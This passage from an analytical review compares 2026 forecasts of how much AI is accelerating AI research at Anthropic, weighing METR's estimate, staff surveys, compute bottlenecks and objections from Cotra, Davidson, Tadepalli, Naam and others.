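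The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's data, so an error in either would shift their dates together. The last method is the least convincing because it keeps runs that were very unlikely under the model. When a forecast misses by that much, the model's structure may be wrong as well as its settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a pace of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

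METR's range is wide enough that its low end would justify a much smaller update. The low end is 1.3 times the old pace, and with AI accounting for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make the pace about 1.23 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an AI speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and was among the people whose expectations the result exceeded. METR's low end would fit that forecast, but its central estimate is far above it.

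Cotra, who helped popularize forecasting AI by the computing power it requires, had already revised her forecasts once that year. In January she predicted how well AI would write software by the end of 2026. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that those predictions already felt "much too conservative", because METR had measured a longer time horizon than she expected. In November she called METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

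Cotra works backward, unlike the survey-based forecasts. She starts with a doubled overall pace of progress and calculates how much faster staff must be working. Better algorithms account for only part of progress, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the cause of the speedup is uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor gain must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

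She then corrects for something Greenblatt's formula leaves out, which is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose research becomes 20 percent harder with each year's worth of ordinary progress, and new staff and chips normally make up for it exactly. A lab whose research goes 2.5 times as fast uses up two and a half years' worth of ideas in one year. With Greenblatt's exponents, the labor acceleration needed to keep up a doubled pace would rise from 5.3 to about 8.7 over that year. Cotra's rough figure for the present is 10, as if researchers at Anthropic experienced ten days for every day that passes outside.

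She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models make them about 12 times faster. The agreement is weaker support than it looks. With Greenblatt's central exponent, and without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, staff who work 12 times faster would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. If the elasticity between labor and compute were 0.5, the same gain would make progress 1.68 times as fast, almost exactly the pace that METR attributes to AI. But then the speedup from AI's help with labor would be close to its limit of 1.8, and the self-reports would be a reason to expect little further acceleration. Since staff have overestimated their gains before, the most likely explanation is that the true figure is below 12.

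In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought writes that he now thinks AI is much more likely to automate its own research soon, because it already helps more than he had realized and is improving faster. He raised his estimate only moderately for an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating after that point without more compute. A speedup of about two without a visible shortage of compute rules out the strictest views, on which faster staff achieve almost nothing without more chips. Compute could still become the limit later, which he always considered more plausible. He adds that some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales of training, and so would have to wait for more chips.

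Davidson also points out that forecasters who doubt AI's role still need to update their forecasts. If something other than AI sped up progress, then a given amount of research effort yields more than they thought. Davidson stresses in a revised version that this also makes a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, though by less than if AI were the cause.

Todd also revised his forecast. In the spring he had expected AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated. After the assessment he extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other people who revised their views, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence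 by 2030. Mowshowitz made only a small update, and he thinks that people who made a large one had misjudged the earlier evidence.

### Experiments, compute and slow adoption

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most direct challenge to the November forecasts. Tadepalli at first accepted them and wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later became less comfortable with his position. He argues that more compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but labs also use compute to test ideas before they train their main models.

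Under Greenblatt's formula, if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it, research would go 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI. Four times as much compute would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take almost eight times as much. So extra experiment compute could well explain a substantial part of the speedup, but it is less likely to explain all of it.

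Tadepalli also objects that METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and why, provides little evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce an AI that outdoes experts in every field. People who expect slow progress often think that this step depends on collecting data in fields other than AI research, and nothing in METR's assessment should change their minds. This objection weakens the forecast about all white-collar work but not the forecast of automated research in 2027.

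A reader of Greenblatt's April post made a more general point about bottlenecks. Suppose a lab can write the code for 10 experiments a week, run 13 and analyze 40. If AI makes coding four times faster, every programmer can truthfully report a fourfold gain, but the lab completes only 13 experiments, 30 percent more than before. Other readers replied that a lab would move people and money to running experiments. Greenblatt agreed with the principle but doubted that it was the main reason the company-wide gain was less than fourfold.

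In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes in real work inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates that extend METR's time horizons with the capabilities index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The figures in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times longer than either. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

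This is strong evidence against using the extended time horizons to describe ordinary work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had put the gap between time horizons on METR's tasks and on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies at only a factor of 2 or 3, and thought it wasn't growing quickly. He had also underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, where horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks and he had expected a factor of 4. Correcting that error accounted for much of his 2026 shift towards expecting faster progress.

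Naam's data are less relevant to uplift. An engineer who gives an agent a two-hour task, corrects the result and starts another can gain a great deal from a model that could never do a month's work unaided. His objection is therefore stronger against the April forecasts, which relied on time horizons, than against the November ones.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organizations have to build useful products around new methods and then change how they work. The essay came out a month after Amodei's 90 percent prediction and before most of the labs' figures, so it applies to them mainly by extension. Its argument about research papers also applies to counts of merged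 code. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is unclear how much of this becomes progress, partly because researchers crowd around the same popular ideas.

Their argument about slow adoption applies less to the labs. Anthropic's staff went from occasionally using a chatbot to having Claude write most of their code in little more than a year, and they face few of the rules that slow down hospitals and banks. The argument is a better reason to doubt that the rest of the economy will change as quickly once AI research speeds up.

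### The weight each figure gets

The forecasters differ most in what they do with staff surveys.

| Forecaster | Evidence with the most weight | Use of staff surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Conversations with Anthropic staff and his own use of the models | Reduces the fourfold figure to about 1.55 |
| Todd, spring 2026 | Benchmarks and revenue | Notes the rapid rise but doubts the level |
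| Kwa, July 2026 | Code output | Treats them as a sign that AI helps with more than code |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Coding uplift, with revenue and time horizons | Uses the trend and discounts the level |
| Cotra, November 2026 | METR's measured pace | Checks her own estimate against them |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | METR's measured pace | Extends them as one method among several |

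None of these calculations uses the share of code written by AI as an input, and code output has had only slightly more influence. Kwa's 2.83 is the only estimate here that starts from code output. With Greenblatt's weights, it would give an overall pace of about 1.5, between the spring forecasts and METR's estimate.

Todd and the AI Futures Project do use another kind of share, Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated. A share of tasks is better suited to predicting the date of full automation than to estimating the present speedup, because full automation means a share of 100 percent. But extending the chart in a straight line to 100 percent assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If the last tasks are choosing which experiments should get scarce compute, the share could level off just below 100 percent, while staff still spent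 their whole day on the remaining tasks.
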